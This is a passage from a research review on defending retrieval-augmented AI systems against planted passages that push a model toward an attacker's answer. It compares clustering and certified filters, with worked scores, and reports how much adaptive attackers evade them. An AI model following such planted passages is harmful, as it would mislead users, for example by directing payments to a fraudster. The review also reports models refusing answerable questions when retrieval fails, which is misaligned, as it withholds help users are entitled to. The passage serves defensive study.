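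The tests with several planted passages at once used a cleaned-up version of the data, in which every honest passage contained the right answer. With four of ten passages planted, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. Both figures are low, given that honest passages outnumbered planted ones six to four. The planted passages also had the lowest ranks, which favors a system that relies on rank. The tests with 50 passages have the same limitation. The attacker controlled up to 20 passages, but these were the bottom 20 and held less than 4% of the total weight under the exponential weighting.

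### Certified successors from 2026

Newer systems with provable guarantees compare passages as lists of numbers, without having the model answer from each one. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) feeds the question to a separate open model, first alone and then with each passage, and records how the model's internal state shifts. It removes the part of the shift that all the passages share, finds a central point that a minority of outliers cannot move far, and keeps the passages closest to that point, up to at most half of the total.

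Under their theorem, the kept passages include no planted ones if three conditions hold: planted passages are fewer than half, honest passages cluster together, and every planted passage lies far enough from every honest one. The last condition assumes much of what a defender would want proved. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that false passages may not always be separated this way, and an operator cannot check the condition on a live question without knowing which passages are planted. They also assume that the attacker cannot access the model that measures the shifts, whereas RobustRAG's certificates hold even if the attacker knows everything.

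*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes small subsets of the retrieved passages and turns each subset into an embedding. It then looks for the smallest ball that is centred on one of these embeddings and contains more than half of them. The model answers from a weighted average of the embeddings in the central subset. On MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, accuracy was 71% and the attack success rate was 1% when a fifth of the passages were planted.

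The proof requires more than half of the subsets to be clean, which is stricter than requiring more than half of the passages to be clean. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. With two planted passages, 28 pairs are clean, but with three, only 21 are, so the condition fails. The proof limits how far planted passages can move the final embedding, but it does not establish that the answer stays correct, since passages that disagree can have very similar embeddings. The paper is also inconsistent, since it states that the method does not require clean and planted passages to be strictly separated, but later relies on a separability assumption to argue that the centre of the ball stays with the clean passages.

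## Removing passages that agree suspiciously well

When several passages appear to share an author, a system can count them as one source or remove them all. In the *Chipmunks* example, three planted passages name Zachary Levi and two genuine ones name Jason Lee. Counting the planted passages as one source puts Levi's probability at 20%, and removing them lowers it to 6%. Removal is riskier, because if the system mistakes the two genuine passages for the suspicious group and removes them instead, Levi's probability is above 98%.

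Systems that remove passages look for the suspicious group by comparing the passages' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meaning close together. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.

### Keep the tight group or remove it

A group of very similar passages may be the reliable core of the search results, or an attacker may have planted them. Which is more likely depends on how many planted passages the retriever returns.

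*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) retrieves 50 passages, embeds them with a different model from the retriever's, sorts them into three clusters and keeps only the largest. With five planted passages per question on Natural Questions, this step alone cut attack success from 67% to 33%. A separate check on wording, also used alone, cut it to 4%. Keeping the largest cluster makes sense when five of the 50 passages are planted, but when the system retrieved only five passages, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues blame unreliable clustering on such a short list, but five planted passages can also fill the whole list, leaving no legitimate passages to keep.

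TrustRAG and CoordGuard remove the group of passages that are most similar to one another. Both methods assume that the attacker has planted at least two passages and that these resemble one another more than genuine ones do, because they all have to match the question well enough to be retrieved and support the same false answer. Ordinary outlier detection therefore targets the wrong passages. Li and colleagues, who present CoordGuard in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, found that removing the least relevant passages caught every planted passage in only 8% of attacks and removing the most isolated ones did so in 17%, compared with 73% for removing the most similar group.

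*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that removes documents packed too tightly around the centre of a cluster, but only if a second check also flags them. In the second check, a language model lists the entities in each document and the relations between them, and compares the result with a few documents that people have verified. But the published formula flags documents whose similarity to the centre is *below* a threshold, so a program that followed it would remove loosely placed documents and keep the tightly packed ones.

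Li and colleagues re-ran SeCon-RAG and describe it as splitting the passages into two clusters and keeping the more self-consistent one. In their test, that cluster contained the attacker's passages, and the attack succeeded 40.7% of the time, compared with 15.3% against CoordGuard. Anyone adopting SeCon-RAG should check whether its code keeps or removes the more self-consistent cluster.

### TrustRAG's two stages

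TrustRAG, which Zhou and colleagues released in January 2025, filters by similarity first and consults the model's memory afterwards:

1. The system embeds the retrieved passages and splits them into two clusters with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each passage to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the clusters settle.
2. It treats the denser cluster as suspicious.
3. It checks how many words the passages in that cluster share, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common in the same order. If the overlap is high, it discards the cluster. Otherwise it keeps it.
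4. The model writes a recalled passage.
5. The model sorts the recalled passage and the surviving retrieved ones into consistent groups, and drops what looks malicious or irrelevant.
6. The model compares its own knowledge with the retrieved information and answers from whichever it judges more reliable.

The word-overlap check protects honest passages from being removed. K-means always produces two clusters, even when there is only one planted passage or none, so one cluster will always look denser. Zhou and colleagues found that pairs of planted passages shared far more words than pairs that included an honest one. A cluster of one planted passage and some honest ones should therefore have low overlap and be kept.

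A single planted passage can survive the first stage. With one planted passage among five, Llama 3.1 8B gave the attacker's answer to 73% of questions from Natural Questions with no defence, 50% after the first stage, and 9% after both stages. With two planted passages, the first stage alone reduced attack success to 2%.

The second stage depends on how much the model already knows. Llama answered 70% of those questions correctly without any passages. On clean data, the first stage alone lowered its accuracy from 71% to 65%, but the two stages together raised it to 82%. Li and colleagues re-ran TrustRAG on other questions from the same collection using Qwen2.5-7B, which knew only 15.5% of the answers. Adding the second stage lowered attack success from 31.3% to 27.0% but also cut clean accuracy from 29.9% to 21.7%. The two tests differed in other ways, including the planted passages, but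 a model that knows little can't do much to correct the first stage.

A filter that examines passages one at a time can catch a lone planted passage without using the model's own knowledge. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) flag passages that are unusually similar to the question or unnaturally worded. They set the similarity threshold using a random sample of the collection. Taken literally, this threshold would flag almost any good search result, because a retriever picks passages much closer to the question than randomly chosen ones are.

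### How CoordGuard scores a group

CoordGuard, from October 2026, looks for passages that are close both to one another and to the question. It starts by giving every pair of passages a weight:

wᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ × min(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between passages i and j, and sᵢ is the similarity between passage i and the question. Because the formula takes the smaller of sᵢ and sⱼ, a pair gets a high weight only if both passages are relevant.

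The system then compares each weight with the others in the same list:

zᵢⱼ = (wᵢⱼ − median of the weights) / MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a weight from the median. If z is above 1, the system links the two passages. Passages connected by links, directly or through others, form a group, and each group C gets a score:

score(C) = D × R × ln(1 + |C|)

D is the average similarity between members of the group, R is their average similarity to the question, and |C| is the number of members.

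Take the five *Chipmunks* passages and suppose that the three planted ones each have a similarity of 0.8 to the question, while the two honest ones have 0.7 and 0.6. With made-up but plausible similarities between passages, the weights come out as follows:

| Pair | Similarity S | Smaller s | Weight w | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two planted passages (3 pairs) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.8 |
| Planted and first honest (3 pairs) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0 |
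| Planted and second honest (3 pairs) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | −1.0 |
| The two honest passages (1 pair) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | −0.5 |

The median weight is 0.49 and the MAD is 0.13. Only the planted pairs exceed 1, so the three planted passages form the only group. Its score is 0.9 × 0.8 × ln 4, or about 1.0. If the system removes the group, the model reads two passages that both name Jason Lee.

CoordGuard detects passages that cluster closely around the question, whether or not they agree on the answer, because its calculation doesn't depend on what the passages claim. When Li and colleagues planted passages that each gave a different wrong answer, a group still formed for 94% of questions.

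The score also doesn't show whether an attack has occurred. z compares pairs only within one list, so some pair nearly always stands out. When set to remove the top group every time, CoordGuard removed passages for 92% of attacked questions and 90% of clean ones, taking out about half of the five passages on average.

CoordGuard did worst against a single planted passage, which Li and colleagues attribute to the passage having no partner to be grouped with. In a controlled test, attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time with one planted passage and 6.7% with two. Without the defence, attacks with one planted passage succeeded 48.4% of the time, so the filter still stopped more than half of those that would have succeeded. It probably often removed the lone passage along with genuine ones that resembled it.

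### What removal costs

An operator can have CoordGuard remove the top group every time or only when its score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator scores a set of clean questions and picks a percentile of their scores, which requires no examples of attacks. At the 80th percentile, about one clean question in five will still lose passages.

Li and colleagues tested both settings on Natural Questions with Qwen2.5-7B, five passages per question and up to three of them planted. They counted attack success only on questions where at least one planted passage reached the top five, which was 94.1% of them. They also tried two embedding models, e5 and Contriever:

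| Setting | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.8% | 15.8% | 57.6% |
| Always remove, e5 | 19.2% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Always remove, Contriever | 25.4% | 22.4% | 21.1% |
| Threshold at the 80th percentile, Contriever | 31.5% | 21.2% | 33.1% |

Always removing the top group with e5 gave the lowest attack success, but it also eliminated nearly four fifths of the clean accuracy that retrieval had added. The model was right 15.5% of the time from memory alone, and retrieval had raised that by about 17 points. Clean accuracy was higher, at 24.6%, when the team removed the same number of passages at random, so the filter removes useful passages more often than chance would.

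Under attack, always removing with e5 cut attack success by 41 points but raised accuracy by only four. Among questions on which the undefended model had given the attacker's answer, the filtered system was right 21.0% of the time, repeated the attacker's answer 12.2% of the time and gave a different wrong answer 60.8% of the time. That may be acceptable if the attacker's answer would be especially harmful, such as one directing payments to a fraudster. For general questions, one wrong answer is often about as bad as another, so the threshold looks better.

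A lower threshold may work even better. With Contriever, the most aggressive threshold that kept clean accuracy above 30% gave 30.2% clean accuracy and 26.7% attack success. Compared with no defence, this lowers clean accuracy by less than three points and cuts attack success by more than half.

The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, always removing the top group lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points and cut attack success from 73.5% to 30.9%. The evidence for such a question is spread over passages on different subjects, so it is less likely to form a single group.

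Two softer versions of the removal did badly. The first kept one central passage from the group, which resembles counting the group once, and the second refilled the gaps from further down the search results. Attack success rose to between 45% and 49% because these variants kept planted passages or brought them back. When the replacements contained no planted passages, refilling raised the share of correct answers on the questions lost to the attack from 21.0% to 40.2%. A real operator, however, would not know how far down the search results the planted passages go.

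### GuardRAG and RAGDefender

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, build the refill in from the start. Their system, also from October 2026, retrieves ten passages where an ordinary one would retrieve five, so that enough remain after filtering. It drops near-duplicates (similarity of 0.98 or more), clusters the rest and removes the most suspicious cluster of three or more passages. The suspicion score uses the same ingredients as CoordGuard's:

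suspicion = r × ln(size + 1) / σ

Here r is the similarity between the question and the cluster's centre, and σ is the average distance of the cluster's members from that centre.

GuardRAG also sets how close passages must be to count as one cluster separately for each question. It finds the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and sets the limit in the middle of the largest gap between them. If the limit is above 0.702, a cap based on clean search results, the system leaves all the passages ungrouped and removes none.

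Much of the accuracy comes from the extra passages. With three planted passages on HotpotQA and the model Llama 2 13B, clustering and removal on five passages cut attack success from 76% to 8% and gave 60% accuracy. The full system, starting from ten passages, cut attack success to 3% and gave 86% accuracy. GuardRAG cannot remove planted passages when there are only two, but CoordGuard can.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, November 2025) presents RAGDefender, which first estimates how many passages are planted and then decides which ones. For questions that a single passage can answer, it splits the passages into two clusters and picks out the five most distinctive words in the passages. If more than half of the passages contain most of those words, it takes the size of the larger cluster as the number planted. Otherwise it takes the size of the smaller one. RAGDefender can therefore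 treat the majority of passages as planted, but it doesn't always do so.

It then looks for the passages that appear most often among the most similar pairs. If the estimate is N, it takes the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs, which is the number of pairs that N passages can form. An estimate of four, for example, gives six pairs. For each passage, it adds up the squared similarities of the selected pairs that include it, then removes the N passages with the highest totals.

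Both steps are needed. With six planted passages for every genuine one on Natural Questions, attack success averaged 34% using the first step alone, 52% using the second alone (with the estimate fixed at half the passages) and 5% using both. RAGDefender helped less when Kim and colleagues added it to BlendedRAG, an existing retrieval system, where attack success fell only from 90% to 62% on average.

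When the estimate is one, RAGDefender takes the single closest pair of passages and removes one of them. The two have the same similarity to each other, so the score doesn't indicate which is planted, and a lone planted passage may not be in that pair at all. The smaller cluster always has at least one member, so for this type of question RAGDefender removes at least one passage even when there has been no attack.

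### Honest passages also resemble one another

Legitimate pages about the same fact will name the same people and places and often use the same phrases, so a filter based on embeddings can mistake them for coordinated misinformation. Removing them does the most harm when the answer depends entirely on them. In 80% of the clean Natural Questions cases where CoordGuard reduced accuracy, the group it removed contained the only supporting passages. Near-duplicates accounted for 1% of these cases, so dropping duplicates first would have helped little.

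Jiao and colleagues tested this by adding reworded versions of correct passages to clean search results. GuardRAG's accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and the share of honest passages it removed rose from 11.4% to 35.6%. Near-identical copies did not cause a similar drop in accuracy, because the system removes them before it looks for clusters. In this test, the filter removed more of the evidence when passages agreed in different words, which a careful reader would welcome as independent confirmation.

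In one of their examples, the question is which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. Of the ten passages, five planted ones name Montgomery County, four genuine ones support Lehigh County, and one advertises apartments. The largest gap in nearest-neighbour distances put the limit at 0.697, just under the cap of 0.702. All nine passages about the county fell into one cluster, which GuardRAG removed. The model had only the apartment listing left but still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from memory.

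Kim and colleagues report that RAGDefender lowers accuracy on clean data by two points for Gemini and by no measurable amount for the other models. But each of their Natural Questions lists contained only one passage with the right answer, alongside four irrelevant ones. A single correct passage cannot form a suspicious group, so the test leaves out the situation in which several correct passages agree, where the other two filters lose the most accuracy.

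The same caution applies to their evidence that planted passages stand out. On MS MARCO, they measured an average similarity of 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between honest ones, but each list again had only one correct passage, and the rest were loosely related to the question. Jiao and colleagues compared planted passages with the top results of an ordinary search on the same collection. Converted to the same scale, their distances give similarities of roughly 0.93 between planted passages and 0.77 between honest ones. The honest passages were slightly closer to the planted ones, at about 0.82, than to one another. The two teams used different embedding models, which accounts for some of the difference, but the gap in practice is probably closer to what Jiao and colleagues found.

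How tightly planted passages cluster also depends on the attack. Most of these tests used passages from one published attack, PoisonedRAG, and Zhou and colleagues note that its passages vary little. Jiao and colleagues looked at three attacks on three collections, and all the retrieved planted passages fell into one cluster in 862 of 900 cases. For the least uniform of these attacks, on MS MARCO, this happened in 82% of cases. Passages from a campaign like Daejon Love's, spread over profiles on several sites, might cluster less tightly than those from any of these attacks.

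### Attackers who know about the filter

Jiao and colleagues also tested GuardRAG against attempts to evade it. Their main measure, the filtering rate, is the share of retrieved planted passages that the system removes. It doesn't count planted passages that were never retrieved or honest passages that were removed. The filtering rate in the Macungie example is 100%.

| Attack | Filtering rate | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, GuardRAG | Accuracy, GuardRAG |
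|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler attempt at evasion | 99% | 76% | 6% | 88% |
| Attacker who knows the defence | 72% | 77% | 23% | 64% |

The 99% and 72% rates come from different attacks, so the drop doesn't show how one attack changed once the attacker learned about the filter. Against ordinary planted passages on the same collection, the rate was 100%. At 72%, one or two planted passages typically get through when all five are retrieved, and the model may follow even one. GuardRAG still prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but nearly one in four questions got the attacker's answer.

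The other two filters seem to hold up better against attackers who adapt to them. In Li and colleagues' strongest test of this kind, CoordGuard was set to remove the top group every time, and an attacker who adapted to its score raised attack success from 16.6% to 22.5%. Kim and colleagues report 15% attack success when the attacker tried to evade RAGDefender, compared with 97% for an undefended system. These figures don't establish that either filter is more robust than GuardRAG, because each team designed its own attacker. Li and colleagues did not test an attacker that optimised against the complete defended system, and Kim and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

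## Results when retrieval is poor but nobody is attacking

Most searches have no attacker, and on those the filters in the previous section tend to lower accuracy. Astute RAG raised accuracy on ordinary search results in Wang and colleagues' own tests, which used the 1,042 questions and the Google results described earlier. The paper's percentages imply that 295 questions came from Natural Questions, 283 from TriviaQA, 286 from BioASQ and 178 from PopQA.

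The team ran four models from 2024 and compared Astute RAG with several other methods, including InstructRAG and universal self-consistency. InstructRAG prompts the model to explain how the passages support its answer. Universal self-consistency samples several answers from the same input and combines them. It uses about three times as many tokens as the other retrieval methods. The table gives the percentage of all questions answered correctly.

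| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral-Large | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 54.5 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| Plain RAG | 55.5 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 48.3 |
| GenRead | 53.6 | 54.7 | 52.7 | 48.7 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 56.5 | 45.6 | 53.0 | 46.4 |
| Self-consistency | 58.7 | 56.4 | 59.5 | 39.6 |
| InstructRAG | 58.8 | 56.1 | 56.7 | 45.5 |
| Self-Route | 58.1 | 57.6 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
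| Astute RAG | 61.7 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 51.3 |

Astute RAG scored highest on all four models. It beat plain RAG by 6.2 points on Claude, 5.5 on Gemini, 5.2 on Mistral-Large and 3.0 on Mistral-Nemo. Its lead over the next-best method was smaller: 2.9 points on Claude, 1.6 on Gemini, 0.4 on Mistral-Large and 0.1 on Mistral-Nemo, a difference of about one question.

Wang and colleagues report relative gains over the best rival of 6.85% on Claude and 4.13% on Gemini, but the table gives 4.9% and 2.8%. The 6.85% figure matches a run with three rounds of sorting, which scored 62.9%, so it probably describes that setting rather than the default. No number of rounds they tried gives 4.13% on Gemini. The best score there was 59.7%, with two rounds, and three rounds scored 59.2%.

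### How much of the lead could be chance

A single accuracy measured on 1,042 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points:

√(0.617 × 0.383 / 1042) ≈ 0.015

Comparing two methods on the same questions is a little more precise, because only the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If there are 150 of these, the standard error of the difference is about √150, or 12 questions, which is 1.2 points.

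On that assumption, the lead over InstructRAG on Claude (30 questions) is probably real. The lead over Self-Route on Gemini (17 questions) could easily be chance, and the leads on the two Mistral models are far too small to treat as real. The gain over plain RAG is better supported, at 31 or more questions on every model. Plain RAG on Claude stayed between 54.5% and 55.7% when the passages were reordered, so a lucky order doesn't explain the gain either.

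### Most of the gain came before grouping

The filtering test on Gemini mentioned earlier, which left out grouping, gives a rough measure of what each step contributed:

| Version | Accuracy | Correct answers added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 53.7% | |
| Filter the retrieved passages | 54.8% | about 12 |
| Filter retrieved and recalled passages | 57.9% | about 32 |
| Full Astute RAG | 59.2% | about 14 |

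The recalled passage accounts for more than half of the total gain. On PopQA, adding it raised accuracy from 34.3% to 40.4%, and the full method reached 40.5%, so grouping added almost nothing. On Natural Questions, the recalled passage added 5.5 points and the full method added one more. On BioASQ, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 56.6% with the recalled passage and rose to 58.0% with the full method, although these changes amount to only a few questions.

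Wang and colleagues take the last step, from 57.9% to 59.2%, as support for their view that consolidation is critical to the gains. That seems too strong. The difference is fourteen questions, which is close to what chance could produce. The full method also adds summaries, proposed answers and confidence ratings, any of which could have produced the improvement. But the experiment measures grouping only after filtering and recall have been added, and grouping might help more in a system without them.

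Shortening the text is unlikely to be the cause. Wang and colleagues also tested CompAct, an existing method that compresses retrieved passages before the model answers, and it scored 48.4% on Claude and 46.0% on Gemini, seven to eight points below plain RAG. They attribute the lower scores to compression removing helpful text and failing to identify wrong information when passages conflict.

### Which questions benefit

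The overall figures hide large differences between the collections. These are the results for Claude:

| Collection | No retrieval | Plain RAG | Astute RAG | Correct answers added to plain RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 47.1% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 23 |
| TriviaQA | 82.0% | 76.7% | 84.1% | 21 |
| BioASQ | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.1% | 6 |
| PopQA | 29.8% | 36.0% | 44.4% | 15 |

About two thirds of the added answers come from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where retrieval had made Claude worse. On TriviaQA, most of the gain only reverses the drop retrieval had caused, and Astute RAG scores only two points above Claude's unaided score. An operator whose users mostly ask common trivia could get nearly the same result by switching retrieval off.

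The PopQA results support combining the two sources more strongly. Claude answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly from memory and 36.0% with the passages, but combining the two raised accuracy to 44.4%, so memory and passages must often have been right about different questions.

BioASQ gained the least, by 0.3 to 2.8 points across the four models, and at least one rival method beat Astute RAG on it with every model. With Claude, for example, self-consistency scored 61.5% and Astute RAG 60.1%. Wang and colleagues write that the improvements on domain-specific questions are much higher, but the table shows the opposite for BioASQ, the only specialist collection of the four. The reason for the small gain is unclear. Claude knew half of the BioASQ answers, so it had knowledge to contribute, but its memory and the passages may have been right about the same questions.

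*URAG* (2026) reports a test in which models' own knowledge protected them from bad passages. The researchers added ten randomly chosen irrelevant documents to the ten that each system had retrieved. Accuracy held steady on a set of programming tasks that the models already did well without retrieval, but fell sharply on two other sets. This seems to conflict with the TriviaQA result, where Claude knew most of the answers and still lost five points when given retrieved passages. The results probably differ because random documents have nothing to do with the question, whereas Google returns pages close to the subject, which can lead the model to a wrong name.

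Wang and colleagues also report improvements on longer answers to ambiguous questions, which the next section takes up.

### Conflicts and the worst case

On the roughly 200 questions where Claude's memory and the passages conflicted, plain RAG answered about 105 correctly and Astute RAG about 160. Settling these conflicts better accounts for about 55 of the 65 correct answers that Astute RAG gained on Claude.

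The other ten or so are the net result from questions that memory and plain RAG had both answered correctly or both answered wrongly. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose where both had been wrong, and they suggest that the method combines partly correct information into an answer. That may happen, but there were about 370 such questions, and asking a model again with a different prompt will usually produce a few new correct answers anyway.

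The results are similar when the questions are sorted by retrieval precision. Astute RAG was the most accurate method at every level, including where most passages were good, so its caution did not lower accuracy on easy searches. When almost no passage contained the answer, every other retrieval method did worse than Claude without retrieval.

The team tested the extreme case on RGB, a benchmark of how models cope with noisy retrieval, by giving Claude five unhelpful passages per question. Plain RAG scored more than 50 points below Claude's unaided score. Rival methods recovered part of that loss, but only Astute RAG came close to the unaided score.

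This is a good result, but it depends on the questions. A drop of more than 50 points is possible only if Claude could answer more than half of the questions from memory. Matching a model's unaided score would be useless on questions it can't answer unaided.

Some of the damage from unhelpful passages comes from models refusing to answer. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for research groups, includes a test in which plain retrieval did worse than no retrieval on all three models. For the two Qwen models, the cause was refusals. Qwen3.6 declined to answer 74.9% of the time with retrieved abstracts and 22.6% without them, and for Qwen3.8 the figures were 49.8% and 4.0%. When the search missed the right document, these models treated the question as unanswerable instead of using their own knowledge. Plain RAG likewise returned no answer to the *Titanic* question, although the model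 had the answer in its own knowledge. For failures like these, a passage recalled from the model's own knowledge should help even if it isn't grouped with any others, because it gives the model a candidate answer.

### What other teams found

Two other teams have run Astute RAG on clean search results as a baseline for their own defences. Both included Natural Questions:

| Team | Model | Plain RAG | Astute RAG |
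|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o | 76% | 81% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 75% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral-Nemo | 69% | 72% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 66.6% | 59.0% |
| Shen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4% | 62.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Four of the six models gained three to five points, which roughly fits the original results. GPT-4o mini lost nearly eight.

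The method did worse on other kinds of question. Zhou and colleagues found a gain of two to four points on MS MARCO but a loss of two to six on HotpotQA, whose questions require more than one passage. They appear to have sampled only 100 questions from each dataset, so no single difference is strong evidence, but all three models lost accuracy on HotpotQA. A plausible reason is that a passage with half of the answer doesn't agree with the passage holding the other half, and may look irrelevant to the question. The model could then put the two in separate groups or drop one.

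News questions gave the most erratic results. On RealtimeQA, Shen and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 64% to 43% for Mistral-7B and also fell sharply for GPT-4o mini, while Llama 3.2 3B gained two points. With 50 passages instead of ten, Mistral-7B fell from 67% to 26% and Llama rose from 62% to 68%. Outdated knowledge could explain losses on news, but it should have hurt Llama as well. Wang and colleagues warn that the method needs a model good at following instructions and reasoning. That might account for Mistral-7B's losses, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini lost accuracy while Llama, with only 3 billion parameters, gained.

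Nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment on a current reasoning model with ordinary web passages. The closest experiment is Pham and Tran's comparison on Qwen3.5, described earlier, which gave the model facts from a knowledge graph instead.

### Whether reasoning models need the method

Reasoning models might weigh sources against each other without being told to, which would make much of Astute RAG redundant. The original table offers slight support for this. On Claude, InstructRAG, which asks the model for an explanation in a single call, gained 3.3 points over plain RAG, compared with 6.2 for Astute RAG. On Mistral-Nemo, the weakest of the four models, the same instruction lowered accuracy by nearly three points.

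Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) offer the most encouraging evidence in *IRB*. They generated 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles, retrieved five documents for each and let the models reply "I don't know". When the search found every document needed, GPT-5 answered wrongly 15.5% of the time and left 1.8% of questions unanswered. When the search missed at least one, wrong answers rose only to 18.1%, while unanswered questions rose to 26.5%. Across the four reasoning models, wrong answers after a failed search ranged from 15% to 26%. For three of the four other models, the range was 31% to 37%. The fourth, Llama 3.3 70B, was wrong only 18.3% of the time, because it declined to answer more than half of the questions.

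Do and colleagues also found that models that already had the right answer tended to keep it when the retrieved documents were wrong. They conclude that developers should now improve the retriever before the model that reads its results. GPT-5's accuracy was 27 points higher when the search succeeded than when it failed. That difference is much larger than any gain from Astute RAG, but the questions on which searches fail are probably harder in other ways too.

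Other tests are much less reassuring. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added a distracting text to each question in several test sets. A random document barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost between 0.5 and 3 points on the three sets that involve retrieval. A distractor that a language model had written to resemble the question was another matter:

| Model | Test set | No distractor | Similar distractor |
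|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SealQA | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Musique | 87.3 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | SealQA | 60.4 | 37.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Musique | 85.0 | 64.3 |

The two models broke down on different test sets, so a good score on one set is a weak guide to how a model will do on the next. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the models reasoned for longer in the presence of distractors. Similarly, *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which covers models that use tools, reports that reasoning models were less robust to noise than other models in most of its scenarios and tended to make up information that made the noise seem sensible. The model in the *Chipmunks* example did much the same when it decided that Toby Seville becomes David.

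Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from differences in what the bad text contains. When a search misses the right document, the passages it returns often suggest no answer, and a reasoning model can detect this and either decline to answer or rely on its memory. Text written around the question is more likely to suggest an answer. Jeripity Venkata's tests used false sentences of this second kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false sentence almost every time by default, but only 11.8% of the time when told to use its own knowledge.

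If that is right, a current model would benefit less from being told to drop irrelevant passages, but may still benefit from being told explicitly to compare passages with its memory. Astute RAG includes this second instruction, but a much shorter prompt could include it too.

### Does grouping help by itself?

A fair test of grouping would put the passages into random groups and keep everything else the same. Two teams have run this test, both on systems other than Astute RAG.

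*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes WinnowRAG, a system from a different team than Astute RAG's. It turns each passage, together with the question, into an embedding and sorts the passages into ten clusters with K-means. The model answers from each cluster separately. A "critic", which is the same model with a different prompt, then merges clusters that led to the same answer and, over several rounds, picks out answers that look wrong. The system can still keep passages behind a rejected answer if they lie close enough to a remaining cluster.

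With Llama 3 8B, WinnowRAG scored 66.8% on Natural Questions, compared with 56.8% for putting the retrieved passages straight into the prompt. Replacing the clusters with random splits caused what the team calls a moderate drop, and removing the rounds of criticism caused the largest drop. Clustering by content therefore seems to help, but less than the criticism that follows it.

*Efficient Dynamic Clustering-Based Document Compression for Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) reports a stricter comparison, with random clusters that matched the real ones in number and size. The real clusters did better at several noise levels on WebQ, a set of factual questions. However, the clustering was meant to compress documents, not to choose between rival answers.

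Both systems group passages by similarity, so passages that disagree could end up together. Neither includes a passage the model writes from memory. No known test isolates the effect of grouping passages by agreement in a system that also consults the model's memory. A simple test would keep Astute RAG's model-written passage, its filtering and its final comparison of answers, but shuffle the remaining passages among groups of the same sizes. If accuracy barely changed, an operator could drop the grouping on ordinary searches and keep the rest.

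## Questions with more than one right answer

When passages disagree, Astute RAG compares the groups and favours the best-supported answer. This can go wrong when the question is ambiguous. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking what year Michael Jordan was born, with four passages. The first gives 1963, which is right for the basketball player, and the second gives 1956, which is right for Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning professor at Berkeley. The third, which is planted, gives the player's birth year as 1998. The fourth covers the player's early career and doesn't mention a birth year.

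Sorting these three passages by agreement puts each in its own group, and picking any single group leaves out a right answer. In a real search, the answer about the professor would usually be left out, because more pages cover the player and the model's own knowledge of him is better.

The odds calculation for Jason Lee and Zachary Levi assumed that exactly one name was correct, so each passage for one counted against the other. But a page that gives 1956 for the professor is no evidence against 1963 for the player. The defences with provable guarantees can also discard a second correct answer. Suppose a search returns seven passages about the player, one about the professor and two irrelevant ones. RobustRAG's keyword threshold is then 1.6, so it removes "1956", which has a count of 1. ReliabilityRAG would probably mark the two years as contradictory and keep the larger set of passages,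 those about the player.

The passages that give 1956 and 1998 describe different people, so a system should first sort passages by person and then compare answers only among passages about the same person. The professor's birth year then has no competing answer, while 1963 and 1998 have one passage each. The fourth passage can break that tie because it gives 1984 as the year Jordan joined the Chicago Bulls, which rules out a 1998 birth. The worked answer in Wang, Prasad and colleagues' prompts treats this passage as useless, and a system that drops passages without a birth year would also lose this evidence.

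### Three test sets

In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) built a set of questions with more than one right answer from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people, places and works that share a name. For each name, they chose two short passages that shared some wording but were about different entities. A language model wrote a question that the two passages answer differently, and the researchers then searched for more answers among the remaining entities. The set has 36,098 questions, with an average of 2.92 answers each.

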